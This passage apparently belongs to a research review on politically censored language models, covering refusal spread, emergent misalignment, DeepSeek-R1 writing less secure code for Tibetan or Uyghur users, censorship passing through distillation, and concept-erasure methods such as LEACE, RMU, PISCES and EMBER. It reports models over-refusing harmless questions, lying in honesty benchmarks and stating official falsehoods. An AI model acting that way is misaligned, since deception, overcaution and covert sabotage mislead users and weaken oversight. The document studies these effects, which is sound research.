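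*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* leaves open three explanations for why models refuse questions that no rule covers. Companies may make their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer would hurt the company more than an unnecessary refusal. Caution from ordinary safety training may have spread to politics, or state media in the training data may have shaped the responses. The American models' higher refusal rate on China suggests that at least part of the effect can arise without a Chinese mandate.

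### How training examples set the boundary

Outsiders rarely know what examples a company used in post-training, so a controlled experiment is useful. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. After training on refusals alone, the model refused 85 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 9 percent.

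It also refused 74 percent of the 250 safe questions in XSTest, up from 2 percent. These questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). So the refusals spread far beyond politics, although nobody had tried to remove any knowledge.

The researchers then added pairs of training prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something permitted. On 1,539 new pairs, wrong refusals of the permitted prompt fell from 33 to 4 percent, while correct refusals of the manipulation prompt fell only from 92 to 88 percent. For the permitted prompts, the training only kept the model close to its original behaviour, so it added no facts that the original model lacked. A developer can therefore make a model refuse far fewer permitted requests by including similar permitted prompts in its training.

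In refusal training, how closely the harmless examples resemble the refused ones seems to matter more than how many there are. When Xue and colleagues mixed in about 22,000 general chat examples, their Llama 3 model still refused 96 percent of a set of school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests, it refused 1 percent, but it also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often.

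### Telling a misapplied policy from a lost fact

A user who reads that Kosovo belongs to China can't tell whether the model misapplied a rule or lost its knowledge of where Kosovo is. The two faults should produce different test results.

| Test | Misapplied policy | Lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the error | Stock refusal or official wording | Gaps, or invented details that change between answers |
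| Questions affected | Those that resemble censored ones | Those that need the missing fact, however worded |
| Same fact in a neutral task | Usually correct | Wrong or missing |
| Weakening the sensitivity signal | Correct answers return | Answers become guesses |

The Kosovo answer fits the middle column well, because it reads like the standard sentence about Taiwan with the name changed, and because weakening the signal in s314 produced factual answers. A model that had lost its knowledge of Kosovo would more likely have confused it with a neighbour or given the wrong year of independence.

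The diverted answers that CEIAS collected also look like misapplied policy, because they repeat the same few official slogans whatever the country. But nobody has tried to recover the missing answers from those models, and Kimi's ability to describe Australian food doesn't show that it has learned about Australian foreign policy. Some errors, such as the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo, fit either column.

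The distinction also affects whether the answer is dishonest. If Qwen3.5-9B represents Kosovo as a place in the Balkans, its answer is dishonest by the formula in *Truthful AI*, even though neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government wanted anyone to believe it. If the model has lost that knowledge, the answer is a confabulation.

Audits like those the Chinese standard describes could easily miss these errors. Its 5 percent limit applies to refusals, so a false answer, such as calling Kosovo part of China, doesn't count toward it. CEIAS adds that companies probably write the harmless test questions themselves, in which case they can leave out any close to a censored subject and still pass.

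## Does suppression affect unrelated tasks?

A model that calls Kosovo part of China has made a political error, and a developer might accept some of those as the price of obeying a mandate. It would be more serious if training a model to deny the shootings of June 1989 also made it less honest about medicine or worse at writing code. That worry combines three claims:

- Training a model to misstate one subject gives it a general disposition to misstate things.
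- This disposition appears in tasks unrelated to the subject.
- Mandated suppression is training of this kind.

Experiments support the idea that training a model on plainly bad answers, such as wrong medical advice, gives it a disposition that spreads to unrelated tasks. It is much less certain whether political suppression has the same effect.

### From bad advice to lying under pressure

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) puts the share of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20 percent, up from zero.

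In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training also makes models dishonest. They fine-tuned some copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong solutions to maths problems or mistaken medical advice, and others on correct examples from the same fields. They then tested the copies on parts of the MASK honesty benchmark.

On tasks where the model had to provide facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. After training on wrong and correct medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On tasks that called for disinformation, the score was 36.8 after training on insecure code and 71.2 after training on correct code, but it was higher after training on wrong maths than on correct maths.

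The researchers also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its beliefs and its written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers, which was 26.9% before any of this training.

| Field of training | Correct examples | Subtly bad examples | Severely bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Maths | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
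| Medical advice | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

These results are weaker than the MASK results. Judging from the published percentages, each figure in the table rests on only 150 to 180 answers. The increase for severely bad medical advice, from 39 of 176 answers to 61 of 177, is probably real, but chance could easily produce a difference of four or five percentage points. Severely insecure code barely changed the model's result.

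Hu and colleagues then diluted the bad medical advice with ordinary chat examples, which is closer to company practice. When 1 percent of the examples were bad (about 100 of 10,000), Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on the fact tasks fell 25 percent below its original level, and Llama's fell 8 percent. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's share of deceptive answers rose fairly steadily, from 18.9 percent with no bad examples to 26.3 percent when a fifth were bad. Llama's share rose and fell, and was lower when half the examples were bad than when 30 percent were. Scores on tests of general knowledge, maths and coding barely changed in either model, so a company that tested only those abilities would miss the loss of honesty.

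In another experiment, Llama acted as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom were biased towards harmful choices such as a return to binge drinking. The researchers then trained it on the conversations that users had rated highest. This resembles political post-training in that a developer can also reward a model for saying what graders want to hear. The share of deceptive answers was 27.9 percent when no users were biased, 30.5 percent when 10 percent were, and 36.5 percent when all were. The difference between the first two figures is only about five answers.

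### One disposition or several

These experiments show that dishonesty can spread, but not necessarily to every task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. The model's hidden states for a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If political suppression works the same way, it could do a lot of harm on a few tasks but very little on average.

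Different kinds of lying also look different inside a model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes trained on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but none of the probes detected lies told to please the user. Base models represented such lies more like other falsehoods, so post-training seems to have made the representations less alike. But different kinds of falsehood can still share a direction when probes transfer poorly between them. Hollinsworth and colleagues' broadly trained probes detected Chinese models' political falsehoods, so these must have something in common with ordinary falsehoods.

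According to DeTure, Su and colleagues propose that narrow training shifts a model's overall "character". *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports a result consistent with this idea. Models fine-tuned on narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian traits told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies in a separate task, compared with 1.03 before fine-tuning.

If training spreads to unrelated tasks by changing the model's character, the effect of political suppression should depend on the character that the training examples suggest. Someone who recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is careless or malicious, and is probably unreliable about other things too. But the official account of June 1989 may come from a government spokesman who is perfectly accurate about chemistry. A model trained on official narratives could learn to act like that spokesman on Chinese politics and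 otherwise stay the same, so results on bad medical advice may not carry over to politics. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Removing refusals in one field

A second line of research changed models' refusals instead of their factual knowledge. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) took two models that refused many harmful requests and trained them to refuse less often in one field. The table shows refusal rates before and after training that targeted general safety requests.

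| Type of request | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% → 36.6% | 98.0% → 18.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% | 93.0% → 13.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% | 100% → 62.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% | 100% → 71.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% → 9.5% | 32.0% → 25.0% |

Targeting cybersecurity affected other fields much less. Mistral's refusals of safety requests fell from 94 to 64 percent and Qwen's from 98 to 91 percent, but refusals in most other fields changed little. The researchers found a possible reason in Mistral's hidden states, where the direction for safety overlapped with those for all the other fields, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with the one for safety.

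Adding examples of refusals from the other fields limited the spread. Mistral's refusals of cybersecurity requests then returned to their original level, but its refusals in the bias category recovered only to 56.5 percent.

This is only indirect evidence about mandated suppression. Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals, whereas a mandate usually leads developers to add them. They also measured whether the models refused, not whether their answers were true, and a model that refuses less is not necessarily less honest. The affected fields were all kinds of request that safety training covers, so they were more closely related than Chinese history and medicine are. Still, the experiment shows that an intervention on one subject can change how a model treats another, and that examples from the other subject can largely prevent this.

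### Insecure code for customers in Tibet

The best-known evidence that political suppression might harm an unrelated skill comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security and varied only the system prompt. One version told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs, Falun Gong, the Islamic State or large American firms.

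CrowdStrike tried 121 variations and requested each piece of code five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results. A language model scored the security of each piece of code. A human rater checked 85 of them, and the model was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of those cases.

Without any added words, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. The relative increase is

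(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 0.43,

or 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". The company also found significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, but does not publish separate rates for them.

In one example, R1 wrote code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code and assured the user that it had followed "PayPal's best practices". The code was also not valid PHP. In another example, R1 built a website for Uyghurs and left the administration page open to anyone. A similar site for football fans also had flaws, but they were less severe.

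R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. When it refused, its reasoning contained a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, and then ended with a one-line refusal. Censorship of these coding requests explains the refusals without assuming a general disposition.

CrowdStrike suggests that emergent misalignment caused R1 to write insecure code, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to do so. In this explanation, training R1 to follow the Communist Party's values led it to form negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which made its code worse when those words appeared.

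Chance may also explain at least the size of the effect. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers. If the 19 percent figure also rests on 250 answers, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one of every thirty comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120. The company does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Chance alone is less likely to explain why Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had the same effect.

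R1 might also have picked up the associations in pretraining, from state media or from poorly written code that mentions these groups. Running the same test on DeepSeek's base model could help settle this. CrowdStrike found a similar and often stronger effect in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Since Meta pretrained Llama, the effect probably came from those answers, but R1 could still have acquired it in its own pretraining.

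A simpler possibility is that R1 gets distracted and may check the code less carefully if it spends part of its reasoning on whether to help a "sensitive group". A Western model might also write worse code when its instructions contain irrelevant political details. CrowdStrike tested other companies' models but does not report how much the same words changed the security of their code, so readers can't tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

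The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records similar results from September 2025. These come from an earlier CrowdStrike test, so they are not an independent replication, and nobody else seems to have published one. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its newer models may behave differently.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show a general disposition. R1's code got worse when certain words appeared in the prompt, and without them it was about as secure as CrowdStrike expected from a model of its kind. Frank's comparison also suggests a narrower effect, since censored Qwen models gave close to neutral answers to matched questions about Western events. The misplaced answers about Kosovo and other countries show that suppression can spread to similar political questions, but they are little evidence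 of how it affects medicine or arithmetic.

### What a second model learns from a censored one

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), offers an indirect way to check whether censorship has changed a model's behaviour in general. If it has, a student trained on that model's answers about ordinary subjects might show some of the same change.

The AI company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and its founder, Cyril Gorlla, published the results in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. To test whether censorship carried over, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a comparable one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek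 was about 45 points more restrictive about the Chinese subjects, but every distilled model stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

Several readers objected that the null result was to be expected because the training material covered only finance. Gorlla replied that the purpose was to check whether censorship could pass through unrelated material. Another reason to expect a null result was that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS started from different base models. Research published by Anthropic had shown that a model trained on number sequences from an owl-preferring model can come to prefer owls too, but only if both started from the same base model.

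The result is still useful to a company with a similar plan, and CTGT released its questions and code so others can check it. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the test covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, although not ones distilled from Chinese models.

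Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, got the opposite result with a different student and much broader training. He trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 20,000 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to ordinary prompts. A classifier found only four items that were sensitive in China, and Conmy removed them. When he tested the student on the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues, it denied about 35 percent of the documented facts. Before this training, Llama had denied about 1 percent, and Qwen denied about 44 percent.

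Some of this may be ignorance, since a small base model that has just learned to answer every question confidently will probably make more mistakes than one that hasn't. But the answers to China questions that Conmy added to the training had a large effect. The student's denial rate was 48 percent after training with Qwen's answers to 660 such questions, and about 5 percent with Google's Gemma's answers to the same questions, though Gemma's answers may also have taught the student some of the missing facts.

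It is unclear how the student acquired the censorship. Llama and Qwen come from different families, so the owl result would not predict it. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general may be responsible. The student may also have learned that it was a Chinese assistant and answered accordingly. Conmy ruled out a similar explanation for another inherited trait, Gemma's tendency to express distress, but does not report the same check for censorship.

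The two experiments are compatible. GPT-OSS already had settled ways of answering political questions, and brief training on finance did little to change them. Conmy's student was a base model that learned to be an assistant almost entirely from Qwen. Building a chatbot from a base model in this way is therefore probably riskier than teaching an existing chatbot a narrow skill. Neither experiment tested whether the student became less honest about topics other than politics.

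### The comparison with denials of consciousness

DeTure argues more broadly that many companies' models deny having preferences or experiences as a result of training. To measure these denials, DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a writing task "purely for [its] own enjoyment", completed it, and then described what its thinking had been like. Models that denied having preferences at the start later denied experience in 52 to 63 percent of conversations, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the others.

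DeTure compares a model taught to misrepresent its own states to an employee whose company has trained them to deny having opinions about their work. Anyone who learned of the training would have less trust in what else the employee said about themselves. DeTure concludes that such a model can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else, and cites the work on insecure code and bad medical advice in support.

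The analogy with political suppression is fairly close, since in both cases a developer may train a model to give a fixed answer on one subject, regardless of what the model represents as true. But DeTure's data show only that one denial about a model's inner life predicts another, not that models that make these denials are less honest about other subjects. DeTure leaves testing that to future work.

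Nobody knows whether models' denials of consciousness are false, and DeTure's benchmark doesn't test this. If the denials are true, a model that gives them hasn't learned to misstate anything. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which are also politically censored, were among the most frequent deniers, at 82 to 95 percent. But OLMo-2, an American model not subject to the Chinese rules, denied consciousness nearly as often, so frequent denial isn't evidence of political suppression.

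### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on political denial alone and then measured its honesty in general. In the closest work, Naseh and colleagues explored how R1's censorship transfers to other models through distillation and how far it then generalises. López-Ávila and colleagues measured the spread of refusals, not of false statements.

To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of an uncensored model to give the official narrative about June 1989 and similar subjects, and another to answer the same questions accurately. They could compare the two on MASK, medical questions and coding tasks, with and without politically sensitive words in the prompt. A third copy, trained to refuse the political questions openly, would help show whether any harm came from the false statements or from any restriction on the subject.

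The researchers would also have to mix the political examples with a large amount of ordinary training data, as a real developer would. Diluting the examples this way might prevent a general effect, but the results with 1 percent bad medical advice are a reason not to assume it would.

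## Removing a concept from a model's representations

A developer who doesn't want a model to deny the shootings of June 1989 while knowing about them could try to remove the knowledge instead. Researchers developed the removal methods for other subjects, such as dangerous biology, copyrighted fiction and gender bias, and nearly all the evidence about the methods comes from those subjects.

A successful removal has to pass three tests:

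- The concept is gone, so the model can't answer questions about it in any format.
- Neighbouring and general knowledge remain.
- The concept does not come back after brief retraining.

The third test uses the same reasoning as the honesty fine-tuning of Chinese models. Researchers retrain the model on text about the concept, leaving out the answers to the test questions. If the model then gets those questions right, it had probably kept the answers. Other researchers include the answers and measure how much retraining the model needs before it gets the questions right. A model that has lost the knowledge should need about as much retraining as one that never had it.

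### Projecting out a direction

The simplest way to erase a concept is to delete its direction v from the hidden state h, using the same formula as for ablation:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

This also affects any related fact whose direction is not perpendicular to v. Suppose that a fact has direction u, that u and v both have length one, and that the cosine of the angle between them is c. After the projection,

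u′ = u − cv, and its length is √(1 − c²).

As an invented example, let v = (1, 0) represent the 1989 crackdown and u = (0.8, 0.6) the Western arms embargo that followed. Their cosine is 0.8. Projecting out v turns u into (0, 0.6), which has 0.6 of u's original length. A vector for a fact about silk farming, with a cosine of 0.05 with v, would keep √(1 − 0.0025), or about 0.999, of its length.

This picture helps show why related facts are at more risk, but a vector's length doesn't measure how much the model knows. Later layers may still be able to recover the fact about the embargo from the remaining 0.6. However, a second fact at (−0.8, 0.6) would also end up at (0, 0.6), and the model could no longer tell the two apart.

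The example also has only one direction and one layer. If a developer removed 100 perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.05 with the silk fact, that fact would keep √(1 − 100 × 0.0025), or about 0.87, of its length. A later layer may rebuild the concept from the remaining information. The example also leaves out reasoning. A model may need the crackdown to explain the embargo even if the two directions are perpendicular.

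### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase a concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Take a concept with two values, such as text that mentions the crackdown and text that does not. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden states of the two groups, d = μ₁ − μ₀ the gap between them, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. In this case the general formula reduces to

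r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d.

The fraction measures how far h lies towards the concept's side. It differs by exactly 1 between μ₁ and μ₀, so the formula gives both groups the same average. An ordinary projection along d would also do this, but it ignores how the hidden states vary for other reasons. LEACE uses Σ to account for this variation, and so makes the smallest average change.

Once the two groups of texts have the same average representation, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a classifier that always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including those usually used to train probes, because a linear classifier's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if each text's representation were replaced by its group's average. Since the two averages are equal, the classifier would then give every text the same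 answer.

The guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose that, along some line, half the texts about the crackdown are at −1 and half are at +1, while all other texts are at 0. Both groups average 0, but squaring the positions gives 1 for every text about the crackdown and 0 for every other text, so a nonlinear reader can still tell them apart. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle do something similar.

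*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank texts by whether they contain a concept, even when texts with and without the concept have the same average score. For example, if nine crackdown texts score +1, one scores −9 and all other texts score 0, both groups average 0. But in pairs of one crackdown text and one other text, the crackdown text scores higher 90 percent of the time.

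In one experiment, researchers removed gender from the hidden states that BERT, an older Google model, computed for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical difference in its accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Although the erasure worked as the theory predicted, that difference rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered states.

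Erasing a concept at every layer can do much more damage. When the researchers removed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. An older method, which does not adjust for correlations, raised the loss to 3.24, which means that much of its damage was avoidable. Removing a narrow political concept might do far less damage, since grammar matters in every sentence, but *LEACE* did not test any narrow concepts in this way.

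LEACE also changes hidden states while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the model can leave out this step unless the developer builds it into the weights.

### Unlearning with gradient ascent and RMU

Unlearning changes the weights through further training. The developer collects a forget set, such as articles about the crackdown, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle well.

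Gradient ascent is pretraining in reverse. Instead of adjusting the weights θ to lower the loss on the forget set, the program adjusts them to raise it:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget,

where ∇L_forget is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the size of the step. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, which amounts to minimising L_retain − λL_forget, where λ sets the strength of the forgetting.

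The loss has no upper limit. For a single token, it is 0.7 when the model gives the token a probability of one half and 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand, and it keeps growing as the probability shrinks. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped producing the fact, changing weights that also serve other purposes.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports an attempt at removal that damaged a model's general abilities more than the knowledge it targeted. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and guessing scores 25 percent. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score of the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr only from 65.5 to 59.5 percent. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.5 to 45.2 percent, and its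 conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.00 out of 10.

The same work introduced the method that became Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model's hidden states and ignores its output. In its usual form it minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The hidden state at a chosen layer is h in the model being trained and h₀ in a frozen copy of the original. The first term pulls the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random direction u, scaled by c, so the later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the hidden states for retain-set text close to their original values, and α sets its weight.

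The original version, called CUT, took the hidden state for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracted the one for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed the model along the difference instead of toward a random target. It changed only three layers. Zephyr's biology score fell to 29.3 percent, close to guessing, while MMLU fell by 1.5 points. On the larger model Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent and MMLU from 72.9 to 69.0.

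These results are much better than LLMU's, but the retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training specifically protected neighbouring knowledge. The researchers had also prepared retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but found that the method worked better without them, because training on text close to the forbidden subject tended to restore the model's knowledge of it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods like RMU disturb hidden states without regard to which features they carry.

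### PISCES: editing concept features in the weights

A more targeted approach is to find which parts of the weights store a concept and change only those parts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents a method for doing this called PISCES.

Each layer of a model contains a block called an MLP, which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Its output is a weighted sum of stored vectors,

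a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ,

where the vectors v are part of the weights and the numbers a depend on the text. A single stored vector often mixes several concepts. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes each vector as a combination of many simpler features.

The researchers first look for features that make words about the concept more likely. For Greek culture, they kept a feature whose top words were forms of "Greek" and "Greece", and rejected one that also covered Italians, Egyptians and Americans. PISCES then finds the stored vectors that contain the chosen features most strongly, sets those features to a negative value, rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model. Because the value is negative, the edit goes further than removing the features, much as Frank's stronger interventions on Qwen did.

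Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked 50 open questions about each concept, as well as questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. For the relearning test, they retrained the model on text about the concept with the answers taken out. The table shows average scores as percentages of the unedited model's scores.

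| Model and method | Concept | Similar domain | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES perform almost the same except on the relearning test. RMU fails that test almost completely, because the model recovers 93 percent of its original accuracy after training on text that does not contain the answers. With PISCES, the model recovers about two thirds.

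The averages hide large differences between concepts. These are some of the results for Gemma, again as a percentage of the original score.

| Concept removed | Concept | Similar domain | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 | 31.8 |
| Golf | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100 | 76.9 |
| Uranium | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100 | 42.1 |
| Cannabis | 20.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 | 29.4 |
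| Gun | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 52.0 |

The model's knowledge of golf seemed to disappear almost entirely, but most of it came back after retraining. For uranium, the researchers found features for nuclear topics in general but none specific to the element, and the model kept over a third of its accuracy. A developer who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of the June 1989 crackdown might face the same problem if the autoencoder had a feature for Chinese politics but none for the event.

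A later retest raises more serious doubts about whether PISCES removes knowledge at all. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested eight of the same concepts with open and multiple-choice questions. After PISCES, Llama answered 5.3 percent of the open questions correctly, down from 74.5 percent. But it still answered 51.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 86.2 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. Gemma's multiple-choice score fell only from 74.2 to 60.5 percent.

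So both models could often recognise answers that they no longer produced. This suggests that editing a model's weights can be closer to suppressing its outputs than to removing the concept.

### EMBER: editing the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge remains because most methods edit only the MLPs. Before the first layer, a model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already carry information about Harry Potter, regardless of how the later layers are edited.

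Their method, EMBER, describes the embedding of each token t as a sum of shared features zᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient Yᵢₜ. It keeps features that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in text about the concept as in tokens found only in neutral text. A language model then checks whether the remaining features really concern the concept. Finally, EMBER subtracts them:

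eₜ ← eₜ − δ Σ Yᵢₜzᵢ,

where eₜ is the token's embedding, the sum covers only the concept's features, and δ sets the strength. At δ = 1, the edit removes exactly the part that the features account for. The researchers tried values up to 200 and chose the best one for each concept, so EMBER also often subtracts more than was there.

EMBER edits at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14 percent of the vocabulary. After EMBER and a matching edit to the MLPs removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. But editing a token can also damage its ordinary uses. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

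The researchers tested 18 concepts, including the 11 from the earlier work. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, whereas the PISCES scores above are relative to the original model. "Both edits" means EMBER together with the matching edit to the MLPs.

| Model and method | Concept | Similar domain | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
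| Gemma, unedited | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 | |
| Gemma, EMBER alone | 49.4 | 86.4 | 53.7 | |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 56 |
| Gemma, RMU and EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 51.8 | 47 |
| Gemma, both edits | 37.7 | 77.8 | 51.0 | about 44 |
| Llama, unedited | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 | |
| Llama, EMBER alone | 45.8 | 85.4 | 63.6 | |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 70 |
| Llama, RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 47 |
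| Llama, both edits | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 35 |

RMU alone reduced Llama's score to chance, and brief retraining brought it back to 70 percent. With both edits, the score recovered only to 35 percent, the best result in the table on the third test. The direction of the edit also mattered. When the researchers added random noise of a comparable size to the same embeddings, Llama still scored 76.9 percent on the concept.

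But multiple-choice questions understate the damage to neighbouring knowledge, because a model can often pick a correct answer from a list when it would not produce that answer itself. On open questions about similar subjects, the unedited Llama scored 79.3 percent, compared with 56.1 percent after both edits and 44.9 percent after RMU alone. These figures are probably closer to what a user would notice, because people chatting with a model ask open questions.

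The similar-domain questions also cover other subjects of the same kind rather than facts that depend on the erased subject. For Ireland, one question is about the capital of France. The equivalent for June 1989 would be a question about another country's protests. A model could pass such a test and still have lost knowledge of the reasons for the arms embargo.

EMBER edits English tokens, so Suslik and colleagues expect a concept it removes to remain accessible through other languages. A model that could no longer describe the crackdown in English might still describe it when asked in Chinese.

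### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of incomplete removal, but it's only an option for companies that train a model from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's pretraining data. A language model was used to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. If a training document contained two or more of these terms, a small classifier determined whether to discard it. More than nine tenths of the documents contained fewer than two and skipped the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining data.

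The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on the filtered data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the strongest evidence that removal can last, and it comes from models much larger than those in most filtering experiments. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Likewise, a chatbot whose developer had filtered the June 1989 crackdown out of its training data could summarise an article about it that a user pasted in or a search tool found. A developer under a mandate would therefore probably need to suppress outputs as well.

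A filter also has to catch nearly everything, which is more than the Chinese national standard asks for.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Selective gradient masking is designed to cope with text that a filter misses. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed to confine chosen abilities to chosen parts of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

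| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as safe | The reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled | All weights change as usual |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled text about the subject interferes with the removal less than one might expect, because the model already handles that subject mostly with the reserved weights, so training on the text mostly changes those weights.

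Researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

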